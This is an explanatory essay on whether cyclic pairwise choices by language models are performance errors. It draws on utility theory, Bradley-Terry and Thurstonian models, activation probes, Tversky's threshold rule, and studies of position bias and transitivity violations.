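# Consistent decoded utilities and cyclic choices in language models

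## Preference cycles, utilities and probes

Researchers study what large language models value mostly by offering a model two options at a time and recording which one it picks. Sometimes the choices form a preference cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three options are then called a cyclic triad. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave several models dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. The model gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman, by a clear margin, rather than the athlete.

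Suppose that someone applies a probe to the model. A probe is a small statistical model that estimates some property from the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. This one gives the athlete 1.4, the executive 0.9 and the old woman 0.2. These scores are hypothetical, because Chawla and colleagues left studying the model's internals to future work, and there seems to be no published study that runs a probe on triads known to be cyclic. A result like this could easily turn up, and it is not obvious how to interpret it. The ranking is consistent and agrees with two of the three choices. Perhaps the model has an ordering of the three people and its answer on the last pair failed to express it, which would make the cycle a performance error. Or perhaps the model has no such ordering, in which case the cycle is a capacity failure and the probe's ranking is an artefact of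 the measurement.

### Preferences and utilities

The vocabulary for stating this exactly comes from economics. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. The notation x ≽ y means that she finds x at least as desirable as y. Her answers are complete if, for every pair, x ≽ y or y ≽ x or both. They are transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. By the textbook definition, a preference relation has both properties.

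With finitely many options, a single number per option, called a utility u, can then replace the whole questionnaire, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The proof constructs u by assigning 1 to the worst option, or to all those tied for worst, then 2 to the worst of what remains, and so on until every option has a number. This procedure needs a worst option at every stage, and transitivity guarantees that there is one. The car dilemma has no worst option because each of the three people wins against one of the others, so the procedure cannot start.

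Conversely, giving each option a single number always produces a transitive ranking, even if the choices were cyclic. If u(A) is greater than u(B) and u(B) is greater than u(C), then u(A) is greater than u(C). To reproduce a cycle, u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 20, 300 represent the same preferences.

People often violate transitivity. In an online questionnaire, Osborne and Rubinstein asked the public to compare nine holiday packages in all 36 possible pairs. Of the roughly 1,300 responses they had by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible sets of three. A quarter of respondents violated it in a set where two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order.

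In that case the wording caused the problem, but a cycle can also come from comparisons that each make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each comparison, the buyer sees the two boxes as otherwise equal. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, and these preferences don't help her choose one of the three. In a related explanation for language models, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may hold several orderings, each of them transitive, and that the cycle appears when researchers pool the answers. Majority votes can produce cycles in a similar way, even when every voter is consistent.

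### The forced choice

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method that several later studies follow. They described two outcomes, or states of the world, labelled A and B, and asked the model to answer with a single letter which one it would prefer. The 500 outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Because a model's answer can change each time it is sampled, they asked most questions ten times and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

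They also asked each question in both orders, since models have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is listed. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns the first case into a 50–50 split and leaves the other two as clear preferences.

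Mazeika and colleagues think that "always pick A" is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. The $3,000 example fits this view, and they also find that utilities predict a model's other choices better after the averaging. But the better prediction is weaker support than it seems, because a habit of answering "A" would cancel out in the same way. On either view, a triad should count as cyclic only if the cycle remains after averaging. Chawla and colleagues also varied the wording of the question and the labels on the options.

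### Turning choices into numbers

An outcome that wins 70% of the time calls for a utility with some chance in it. The commonest formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal utilities each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and the probability of choosing the option with higher utility approaches 1 as the gap grows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952.

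The main alternative goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. People who compare the same two specimens of handwriting on different days do not always reach the same verdict, and Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), accounted for this by giving each specimen a typical value and a spread around it. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the utility of an option is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean mu and variance var, and the option with the higher draw wins:

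P(x over y) = Φ((mu(x) − mu(y)) / √(var(x) + var(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.73 that A beats B, 0.73 that B beats C, and 0.88 that A beats C. A Thurstonian model with the same means and a variance of 1.5 for each option gives 0.72, 0.72 and 0.88. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the two models usually fit data about equally well, so the choice between them makes little difference.

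Researchers estimate a utility for each option by finding the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. To test these fitted utilities, they hold out some pairs and check whether the model chose the option with the higher utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this for seven recent models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

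A chooser who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly will still produce some cycles. If options A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the chooser compares each pair only once, the answers form a cycle about one time in eight. Repeating the comparisons removes these accidental cycles, because in the long run A wins most of its comparisons with B and with C, and B wins most of its comparisons with C. If a cycle persists however often one asks, no set of Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for replacing the single score with a richer representation.

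The fitting procedure returns utilities even when the choices are cyclic. Suppose A beats B in 80% of trials, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 60%, with equally many trials for each pair. The best-fitting utilities rank A first, B second and C third, and the ranking alone doesn't show that there was a cycle. The cycle shows up only as a poor fit, with an error of about 23 percentage points on each pair. The utilities imply that A beats B, and B beats C, about 57% of the time instead of 80%, and that A beats C about 63% of the time instead of 40%.

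### Activations, logits and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and revises this vector layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from these probabilities.

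In a forced choice, only two of those tokens matter, "A" and "B". The logit margin is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". At the ordinary sampling setting (a "temperature" of 1), and ignoring all other tokens, the probability of answering "A" is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the margin in place of u(x) − u(y), so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats logit margins as scaled differences in utility.

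The margin is more informative than a single answer. Margins of 0.1 and 5 both favour "A", but the probability of "A" is 52% in the first case and 99% in the second. The margin need not be a difference between two utilities, however. The model computes it separately for every pair, so margins, like answers, can form a cycle in which the athlete is favoured over the executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

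A linear probe takes a vector x of the model's activations, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and adds up the results plus a constant to give a score, w·x + b. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and adjust only w and b until the scores match some property of the texts as closely as possible. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and explains that many researchers keep their probes this simple because a more flexible probe may memorise surface patterns in its training examples, so its results may reflect the probe more than the model. He also warns that the model may not use a property even if a probe can predict it from the activations.

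In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict preferences from a model's activations. They collected 6,000 tasks, including chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and had two models choose which of two tasks to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility for every task. They then gave the model each task by itself and stored the activations at the marker that closes the user's message. They trained the probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the fitted utilities from these activations. They used another 1,000 to choose how strongly to penalize large weights, which limits overfitting, and the last 1,000 to test the probe.

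On those unseen tasks, the probe's scores, the decoded utilities, correlated with the fitted ones at about 0.87 for the model Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the test tasks came from a topic absent from the training set, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. These high correlations measure how well the probe orders a large and varied pool, so a probe can score this well and still misplace three tasks that lie close together. The probe is also trained on fitted utilities, which assign a single number to each task, so any cycle in the choices is lost before training begins.

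Some probes learn from pairs directly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) takes two replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, subtracts the second reply's activations from the first's, and trains a probe to tell this difference from its negative. Such a probe cannot pick up a cycle even though it learns from comparisons, because w·(x − y) equals w·x − w·y, the difference between two separately scored replies. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compares this to reading a price tag off each reply and subtracting, and three price tags always have a consistent order.

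The argument assumes that each option has the same activations in every comparison. This holds when the researchers feed the options to the model one at a time. If they take the activations from a prompt that contains both options, the athlete may have one vector when paired with the executive and another when paired with the old woman, so even a linear probe could give scores that imply cyclic preferences.

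## What a consistent internal ordering would show about cyclic choices

The argument that a preference cycle is a performance error starts from the decoded ranking. The ranking's consistency is weak evidence by itself, because a probe that assigns one number to each option always produces a consistent ranking. The ranking's agreement with two of the three choices also means little. For any cycle, three of the six possible rankings agree with two of the choices and the other three agree with one, so a ranking picked at random would do as well as the probe's half the time.

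The full inference needs four premises:

1. The model's activations contain an ordering of the three options.
2. This ordering is the model's own evaluation of the options, and not some other property of them.
3. The model normally uses the ordering when it chooses.
4. An identifiable factor interferes with this use when the choices cycle.

If the activations contain no ordering, there was none for the answers to reflect, and the ranking comes from the format of the probe. The activations could also contain an ordering by something other than utility. In the car dilemma, the hypothetical ranking of athlete, executive and old woman is probably also their order from youngest to oldest. A model has many uses for information about people's ages, and a probe that had learned to read age would give the same ranking. The model's choices would then differ from the order of the three people's ages,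 which is not a mistake.

An ordering can also be a real evaluation without guiding choice. A restaurant critic may rank three restaurants by the quality of their food and still decide where to eat by price and distance. If her choices form a cycle, her ranking of the food does not show that she made a mistake.

The premise about interference is the easiest to forget. Without it, any departure from the ordering would count as an error, however often it happened, and no pattern of choices could be evidence against the claim that the model has the ordering.

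### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky brought this form of reasoning into linguistics in 1965. As Stich explains in *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Chomsky proposed that speakers have an internal grammar, a set of rules that determines which sentences belong to their language. This grammar is their competence. Their performance is what they say and how they judge sentences, which also depends on attention, motivation and short-term memory. When one of these factors causes a judgement to depart from the grammar, the speaker makes a performance error.

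Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give the example "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Few people can follow it, although it only repeats the construction in "the mouse that the cat bit died". Linguists attribute the difficulty to memory, not grammar, because memory explains its pattern. The sentences get harder with every further clause, and a pronoun in the innermost clause can change how hard they are. "John ate apple the", by contrast, is ungrammatical. An explanation of preference cycles must also account for their pattern. If position bias is the interfering factor, for instance, the cycles should change when the options swap places.

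Psychologists and philosophers later asked whether mistakes in reasoning are performance errors too. Stich describes a questionnaire that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave to 93 people in December 1980, just after Ronald Reagan was elected president. 68% thought Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all, but two things together can't be more likely than one of them. On an optimistic reading, people have sound rules of reasoning, and inattention or confusion keeps them from applying those rules. *Reason and Rationality* sets out the pessimistic reading, that ordinary people lack the competence for many such tasks and rely on simple heuristics. For cyclic choices, the pessimistic reading corresponds to a capacity failure.

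According to a philosophical argument from the early 1980s, no experiment could establish the pessimistic reading. The argument was that the norms of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions about which inferences are sound. A theory of human competence has to predict those same intuitions, so it must credit people with a competence that fits the norms. Whatever its merits for people, the argument does not apply to language models, because nobody derives the norm of transitivity from a model's intuitions. Only evidence about the model can show whether it has a transitive ordering.

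Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of factor that can make performance differ from competence.

One factor is an irrelevant demand in the task. A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" and still do badly when asked which sentence is better English. Having to answer a question about preferences with "A" or "B" might be a demand of this kind. Another factor is limited computation, as when a model has to answer at once but would have answered differently after writing out some reasoning. The last factor is interference between mechanisms. Researchers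 trained a small network on addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. At one stage the network had already formed a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training still lowered its accuracy on new problems. Further training removed the memorised answers, and the accuracy rose.

The addition example is a well-supported case of performance error. The researchers could identify the general method, the mechanism that interfered with it, and the improvement once the interference was gone. Each problem also had a correct answer, which preferences lack. Transitivity requires rejecting at least one of the three choices but doesn't determine which. The choice between the athlete and the old woman counts as the error only because it conflicts with the decoded ranking, so the probe has to supply both the standard and the evidence that the model can meet it.

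### Whether language models have the distinction

Some linguists deny that a model has any competence apart from its performance. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote the linguist Roni Katzir on language models: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". They take his reason to be that the weights and the prompt fully determine the probabilities of the next token. A person who has trouble with the sentence about the mouse can work it out with more time and a pencil, but Katzir thinks that more time and resources would not help a model. Ziv and colleagues, who include Katzir, still hold that nothing suggests more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences.

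The general claim about time is too strong. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one test it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more. Models that write out their reasoning also solve problems that they fail when they must answer briefly. These results show that a wrong answer can come from too little computation, though they do not address the narrower claim about sentences with nested clauses.

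Determinism doesn't support the objection either. The objection should depend on whether one part of the system holds the answer while another part garbles it, and this can happen in a deterministic system. A calculator with a broken display may show the wrong digit every time it adds 2 and 6, and more time won't help, yet its circuits compute the right sum.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a language model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as performance. They compared six models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the same models gave directly to words and sentences, and the probabilities nearly always did as well or better. The models were small or are now old, but the proposal has a clear rationale, since a language model first learns to predict text. It is hard to extend to preferences, because no sentence's probability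 obviously measures the model's preference for sacrificing the athlete, and the logit margins between "A" and "B" belong to the model's answers and can form a cycle.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, more cautiously says that a poor choice of test is not quite what linguists mean by a performance error. He finds closer parallels in two kinds of evidence from inside models. The first is experiments that alter the activations a probe reads and reveal that the model had misrepresented some feature of a sentence. The second is competition between circuits, as in the addition example. Both could show that a model has a capacity its behaviour does not always reflect.

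The distinction can therefore apply to a language model, but we still have to show that it applies to a given cycle. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat such questions as a search for the best explanation. For example, models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word in a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, which explains the error better than an inability to count to three. A failure shows that a capacity is missing only if no equally good or better explanation leaves the capacity intact. Likewise, a performance error is a good diagnosis of a cycle only if it explains the cycle better than the alternatives do.

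### Five explanations of a cycle

The model may have a single ordering, with noise making some of its answers depart from it. Since the model's calculation is the same every time for a fixed prompt, this noise has two main sources. It can come from sampling, when the software draws an answer from the probabilities. The logit margins then follow a single ordering even when the answers don't. It can also come from irrelevant details of wording, in which case the margins vary between paraphrases but follow the ordering on average. In both cases, enough repetition should remove the cycle, and most of the errors should fall on pairs whose decoded utilities are close together.

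This last prediction makes a stable cycle hard to explain by noise. When a ranking matches two of the three choices in a cycle, the one it doesn't match is always between its top and bottom options. In the hypothetical case, these are the athlete, at 1.4, and the old woman, at 0.2. Noise would have to repeatedly reverse the choice with the largest gap while leaving the two choices with smaller gaps unchanged.

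A bias in the answer format is a better explanation here, because it can be strong and systematic. Suppose that the logit margin is the difference between the decoded utilities plus 1.5 in favour of whoever comes first in the prompt. If the athlete comes before the executive, the margin for the athlete is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. If the executive comes before the old woman, the margin for the executive is 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2. If the old woman comes before the athlete, the margin for her is −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3. The model picks the first person every time, and the picks form a cycle. Swapping the order of the options changes the margins but not the decoded utilities. In the last pair, the margin for the athlete is 2.7 when he comes first and −0.3 when he comes second, which averages to 1.2, the difference in utility.

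If a cycle remains after averaging over both orders, a constant bias like this one cannot explain it, but a bias that changes with the content of the options could. For example, the model might avoid answers that associate it with certain words. But the more a bias depends on which two people are in the prompt, the harder it is to distinguish from a valuation that depends on the pair.

On that third explanation, the value the model assigns to an option depends on the alternative. The athlete might score 1.4 beside the executive and 0.1 beside the old woman. A probe that reads each person from a separate prompt would not detect this change and would return a consistent ranking. A probe that reads both people from the prompt in which the model chooses should show each person's score changing with the other person in the pair. Alternatively, the model may represent fixed attributes of each person,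 such as age and occupation, and compare them in a way that no single score per person can reproduce.

A model may also have several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest. Suppose it ranks the options A, B, C in a third of its answers, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest, depending on small features of the prompt. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of the answers. Researchers looking inside the model should find more than one consistent ordering and something that determines which one governs a given answer. Each ordering would be real and in use, and the cycle would come from pooling the answers, not from an error in expressing any one ordering.

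Finally, the model may have no ordering of the three options. It might answer each question from whatever associations the pair brings up, with nothing to keep its answers consistent. A probe would still return three numbers, based on properties that correlate with being chosen in its training examples. If so, probes trained on different examples should often disagree about the triad, and changing the activations a probe reads should have no reliable effect on the choice.

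The cycle is a performance error only if noise or answer-format bias causes it. More than one explanation can apply at once, since a model with several orderings can also have a position bias.

### Tversky's threshold rule

A sensible rule for choosing can produce both cyclic choices and a consistent decoded ranking. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. When two scores are close, the employer ignores the difference and takes the more experienced applicant.

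Suppose that intelligence decides only when the scores differ by 2 or more, and that there are three applicants:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A and B differ by 1 in intelligence, so the employer goes by experience and chooses A. The employer chooses B over C for the same reason. A and C differ by 2, so the employer goes by intelligence and chooses C over A, which completes a cycle.

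Suppose that a language model follows this rule, and that a probe that reads experience from its activations scores A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1. This ranking is consistent and agrees with two of the three choices. It conflicts with the choice of C over A, but not because of any flaw in the probe. That choice was not a mistake either, since the model applied its rule correctly all three times and nothing interfered.

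Researchers who wanted to decode overall preference could still end up with this ranking. If every applicant in their training set has an intelligence score of 1 or 2, intelligence never decides a choice. Any weighted sum of the two scores that reproduces the choices must give experience the larger weight, and it ranks the three applicants A, B, C. If the training set has intelligence scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and experience scores from 1 to 3, intelligence decides whenever two applicants differ in it. A weighted sum that reproduces those choices must give intelligence the larger weight, and it ranks the three C, B, A. Both probes would pass a test on applicants like those in their own training sets, but researchers would draw opposite conclusions from them about what the model "really" prefers.

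Showing that the model uses what the probe reads would not settle the matter either. If someone altered the activations so that A's experience registered as 1 instead of 3, the model would switch from A to B. Experience guides that choice, but it is only one of two considerations, not the model's overall evaluation.

Tversky contrasts two ways of choosing. In the first, the chooser gives each option an overall value and compares the values, which always yields transitive preferences. In the second, the chooser compares the options one dimension at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up the advantages. He proves that with three or more dimensions, the second procedure guarantees transitivity only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. With two dimensions, the condition is slightly looser, and differences need only be converted into advantages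 in the same way on both dimensions, apart from a change of units.

The threshold rule breaks proportionality by ignoring small differences, but a chooser that counts every difference can also produce a cycle. Let A score 1, 2 and 3 on three dimensions, B score 2, 3 and 1, and C score 3, 1 and 2, so that each totals 6. Suppose that large differences count disproportionately, with the advantage on each dimension equal to the cube of the difference. A scores 1 less than B on two dimensions and 2 more on the third, so it beats B by a net advantage of 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. B beats C and C beats A by the same amount.

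According to Tversky, the way options are presented affects how people choose between them. He expects people to give each option an overall value when the options appear one at a time, as when each candidate in an election sets out all of his or her views in turn. If the issues come up one at a time and every candidate responds, he expects people to compare the candidates issue by issue. This difference in presentation may also affect preference probes. Gilg and colleagues, for example, probed models on one task at a time but had them choose between two. If a model evaluates a single option as a whole but compares a pair by dimension, the probe and the choices reflect different processes, and a disagreement between them need not be an error in either.

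Tversky also produced such cycles in people. From 18 Harvard students he selected 8 who seemed likely to use the threshold rule, and had them choose between each pair of five gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. The gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. One student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight showed cycles of this kind, and the pattern was statistically significant for five of them.

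People's own judgments of their cyclic choices were unreliable. In a second experiment, in which students chose among college applicants, one participant saw his cyclic choices and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and thought he had probably used it. Tversky doubts that the rule is irrational, because it saves effort and usually approximates what the person wants well.

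Researchers still dispute whether these students had cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that critics objected to Tversky's statistical analysis. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of cycles is lacking. The dispute is about how to separate true cycles from noise and changes of mind, which is also a problem for experiments on language models. It does not affect the logical point, because a machine can follow the threshold rule even if none of the students did.

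### Whether an unused ranking is a preference

One objection is that a consistent internal ordering, even if it exists, has no bearing on what the model prefers. Tversky defines x as preferred to y if the person chooses x more than half the time. If preferring one thing to another is just a disposition to choose it, then a model that reliably chooses in a cycle has cyclic preferences, whatever ranking its activations contain.

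Mentalist accounts treat preferences as internal states that help cause choices and so explain them. Other things also influence choices, so a model can have a preference and sometimes fail to act on it, which leaves room for performance errors. But a ranking that the model never uses causes no choices, so it doesn't count as a preference on this view or on the view that preferences are dispositions to choose. The two views disagree about a ranking that guides the model's choices among most pairs but is overridden in the triad. A mentalist can say that the model prefers the athlete to the old woman but failed to choose accordingly, while someone who identifies preferences with dispositions to choose has to say that it prefers the old woman.

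That person has some flexibility, because dispositions to choose include dispositions to reconsider. Tversky cites evidence that people who discover cycles in their choices tend to revise those choices to restore transitivity. If a model saw its three answers side by side and dependably gave up the choice of the old woman over the athlete, its behaviour would support the decoded ranking without relying on hidden states. Researchers would need to check that the model was not simply responding to the hint that it had made a mistake.

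Grzankowski and colleagues mention another approach, which justifies talk of mental states by how well it predicts behaviour. If the fitted utilities give a single ordering that predicts the great majority of a model's choices, as in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, this approach might allow us to credit the model with that ordering without a probe and treat its cycles as exceptions. But successful prediction does not explain why the exceptions occur, and the threshold rule shows that they can result from the way a model normally chooses.

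Mentalists need a test for when an internal state counts as a representation, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers one, noting that Harding made a similar proposal in 2023. In Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables behaviour that relates to the feature and holds up under small changes in circumstances.
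- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets and not the ink, because travellers use only the information about the streets to choose their route. A traveller who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, even though the map still represents the streets correctly. Behaviour can therefore be consistently wrong even when the representation behind it is sound. On the performance-error view, cyclic choices are errors of this kind.

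An accurate probe establishes only the condition about information. The others require evidence that the model's choices depend on what the probe reads. Even meeting all four conditions would not show that the model values the options, because Yetman limits the account to states that register how things are and excludes states that resemble goals. A model could represent how much most people would value each option, and use this robustly to predict their choices, without valuing the options that way itself. In the threshold example, the model's record of experience meets all four conditions, but it represents experience rather than how much the model values each option.

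### A precedent from brain imaging

In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) asked whether people's inconsistent choices arise while the brain computes values or in some other step, such as the hand movement that reports the choice. They scanned 33 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Each person made up to 108 choices by moving a cursor to the lottery they preferred along a line on a screen. Each lottery on the line gave an even chance of winning either of two amounts.

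None of the 33 people was fully consistent. To measure how much each choice contributed to a person's inconsistency, Kurtz-David and colleagues found the utility function that best fit that person's choices and calculated how far the choices departed from it in total. They then repeated the calculation with one choice left out and recorded how much the total changed. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex were more active during more inconsistent choices. Activity in overlapping parts of these regions also rose with the value of the chosen lottery.

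In two further tasks, participants moved the cursor to a marked point or to a given pair of numbers. People who were less precise at either task were not noticeably more inconsistent in their choices, which is evidence that neither clumsy movements nor trouble with numbers caused the inconsistency. Kurtz-David and colleagues conclude that it comes from random variation in the computation of value itself. The study does not show how a preference cycle arises, because the evidence is correlational and participants chose among points on a line rather than between pairs drawn from three options.

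Their question also applies to language models, and the answer affects what a probe could find. If interference enters after the model has computed the values, the utilities decoded at the moment of choice should still be higher for the athlete, even though the model chooses the old woman. If the values themselves vary, the utilities decoded at that moment should change with the answer and agree with the choice. A ranking decoded from separate prompts would still disagree with the choice, but this would be because the model's evaluation changed between prompts.

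## Choice experiments on cycles and noise

Researchers can check for noise and position bias without looking inside the model by repeating each question and swapping the order of the options. A model that answers at random is a useful baseline. The three pairwise comparisons among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random answers would form a cycle 25% of the time.

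### How often models cycle

Some experiments try to elicit values by asking a model which of two things it would prefer, or which is morally worse. Others ask it to judge quality, such as which of two answers better follows an instruction. A model can make such a judgement without having a preference, so cycles in these judgements are only indirect evidence about values, though the same biases may affect both kinds of choice.

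Mazeika and colleagues elicited values from 23 models and estimated how often each model's choices formed a cycle on random triads from a list of 500 outcomes. The chance of a cycle fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest. However, random triads from such a varied list are mostly easy to rank. The list also contains about 20.7 million triads, so a rate of 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles, although some of those would be due to sampling noise.

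*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, and corrected for position bias. When a model's first two choices in a triad formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, the paper checked whether the third choice agreed, in this case A over C. It agreed in 95.7% to 100% of cases for eleven of the models and in 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random answers would agree half the time, because the measure leaves out triads in which B beats or loses to both of the others, which can't be cyclic.

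Some gambles are much more likely than others to produce cyclic choices. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open models five sets of gambles that had produced cyclic choices in people, including three sets from Tversky's 1969 study. They found substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of the models. Tversky's students had to judge the chances of winning by eye, but the models read them as fractions or percentages, so difficulty seeing small differences cannot explain the models' violations.

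Models also often violate transitivity when they judge quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare answers that three other models gave to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models wrote the answers. The rate was highest when the three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 20.9% to 22.9% and barely depended on how good the three were. Random verdicts would give a similar rate, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may hardly have been able to tell the answers apart.

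Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three newer models compare long answers to questions. They report cycles in 4.7% of triads for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict, which reduces sampling noise but not position bias. They also excluded some triads that could not be cyclic, so the rates would be lower if all triads were counted.

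### Position bias and close pairs

Xu and colleagues asked for every verdict in both orders and separated the instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same from those where at least one changed. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive much more often in the second group, so position bias contributes. But some violations occurred in the first group, and a constant bias towards one position can't explain those. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that depended on the order, which left few in the first group to test.

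Xu and colleagues also asked the judge to reason step by step before answering. This reduced position bias but made non-transitive verdicts more common. If such verdicts came mainly from position bias or from having to answer at once, they should have become rarer.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion, that position bias causes cycles, but it found no strict cycles. Six small models compared school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. Models whose verdicts changed more often with the order of the texts also had more non-transitive triads, with a correlation of 0.928. The share of triads that formed a strict cycle was 0.0% for every model and both kinds of text.

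Brocai and Becker mostly counted patterns of ties. They treated a verdict that changed with the order of the texts as a tie, and a typical violation had A tied with B, B tied with C, and A ahead of C. The high correlation is partly built in, because the changed verdicts both count as inconsistency and create the ties. The pattern is also compatible with a single ranking of the texts. If a model can detect a difference of two points but not one, texts with scores of 3, 2 and 1 will produce it.

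In both studies, models were less consistent when the options were closely matched or identical. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs of school texts that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the pairs rated closest. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered models two identical investments, nine of the twelve put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one of the two labels. The same models' choices were nearly always transitive when the investments differed and the researchers had corrected for position.

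Irrelevant features can also decide close comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, told models to judge only whether answers followed formatting instructions, then gave the models pairs of answers that did so equally well but differed in some other way, such as how assertive they sounded. The models could declare a tie but did so for only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs. When they scored the answers one at a time, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. As in Tversky's threshold rule, a second consideration decides the choice when the options are close on the first. Tripathi and colleagues did not test whether this led to cycles.

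These findings suggest checking how far apart the decoded utilities are when a cycle among three options conflicts with the decoded ranking. If the three utilities are close together compared with those of other options, a small bias or an irrelevant feature could reverse even the choice between the top and bottom options. If the top and bottom are far apart, the evidence on close pairs gives little reason to call the cycle an error.

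### Three conditions on choice probabilities

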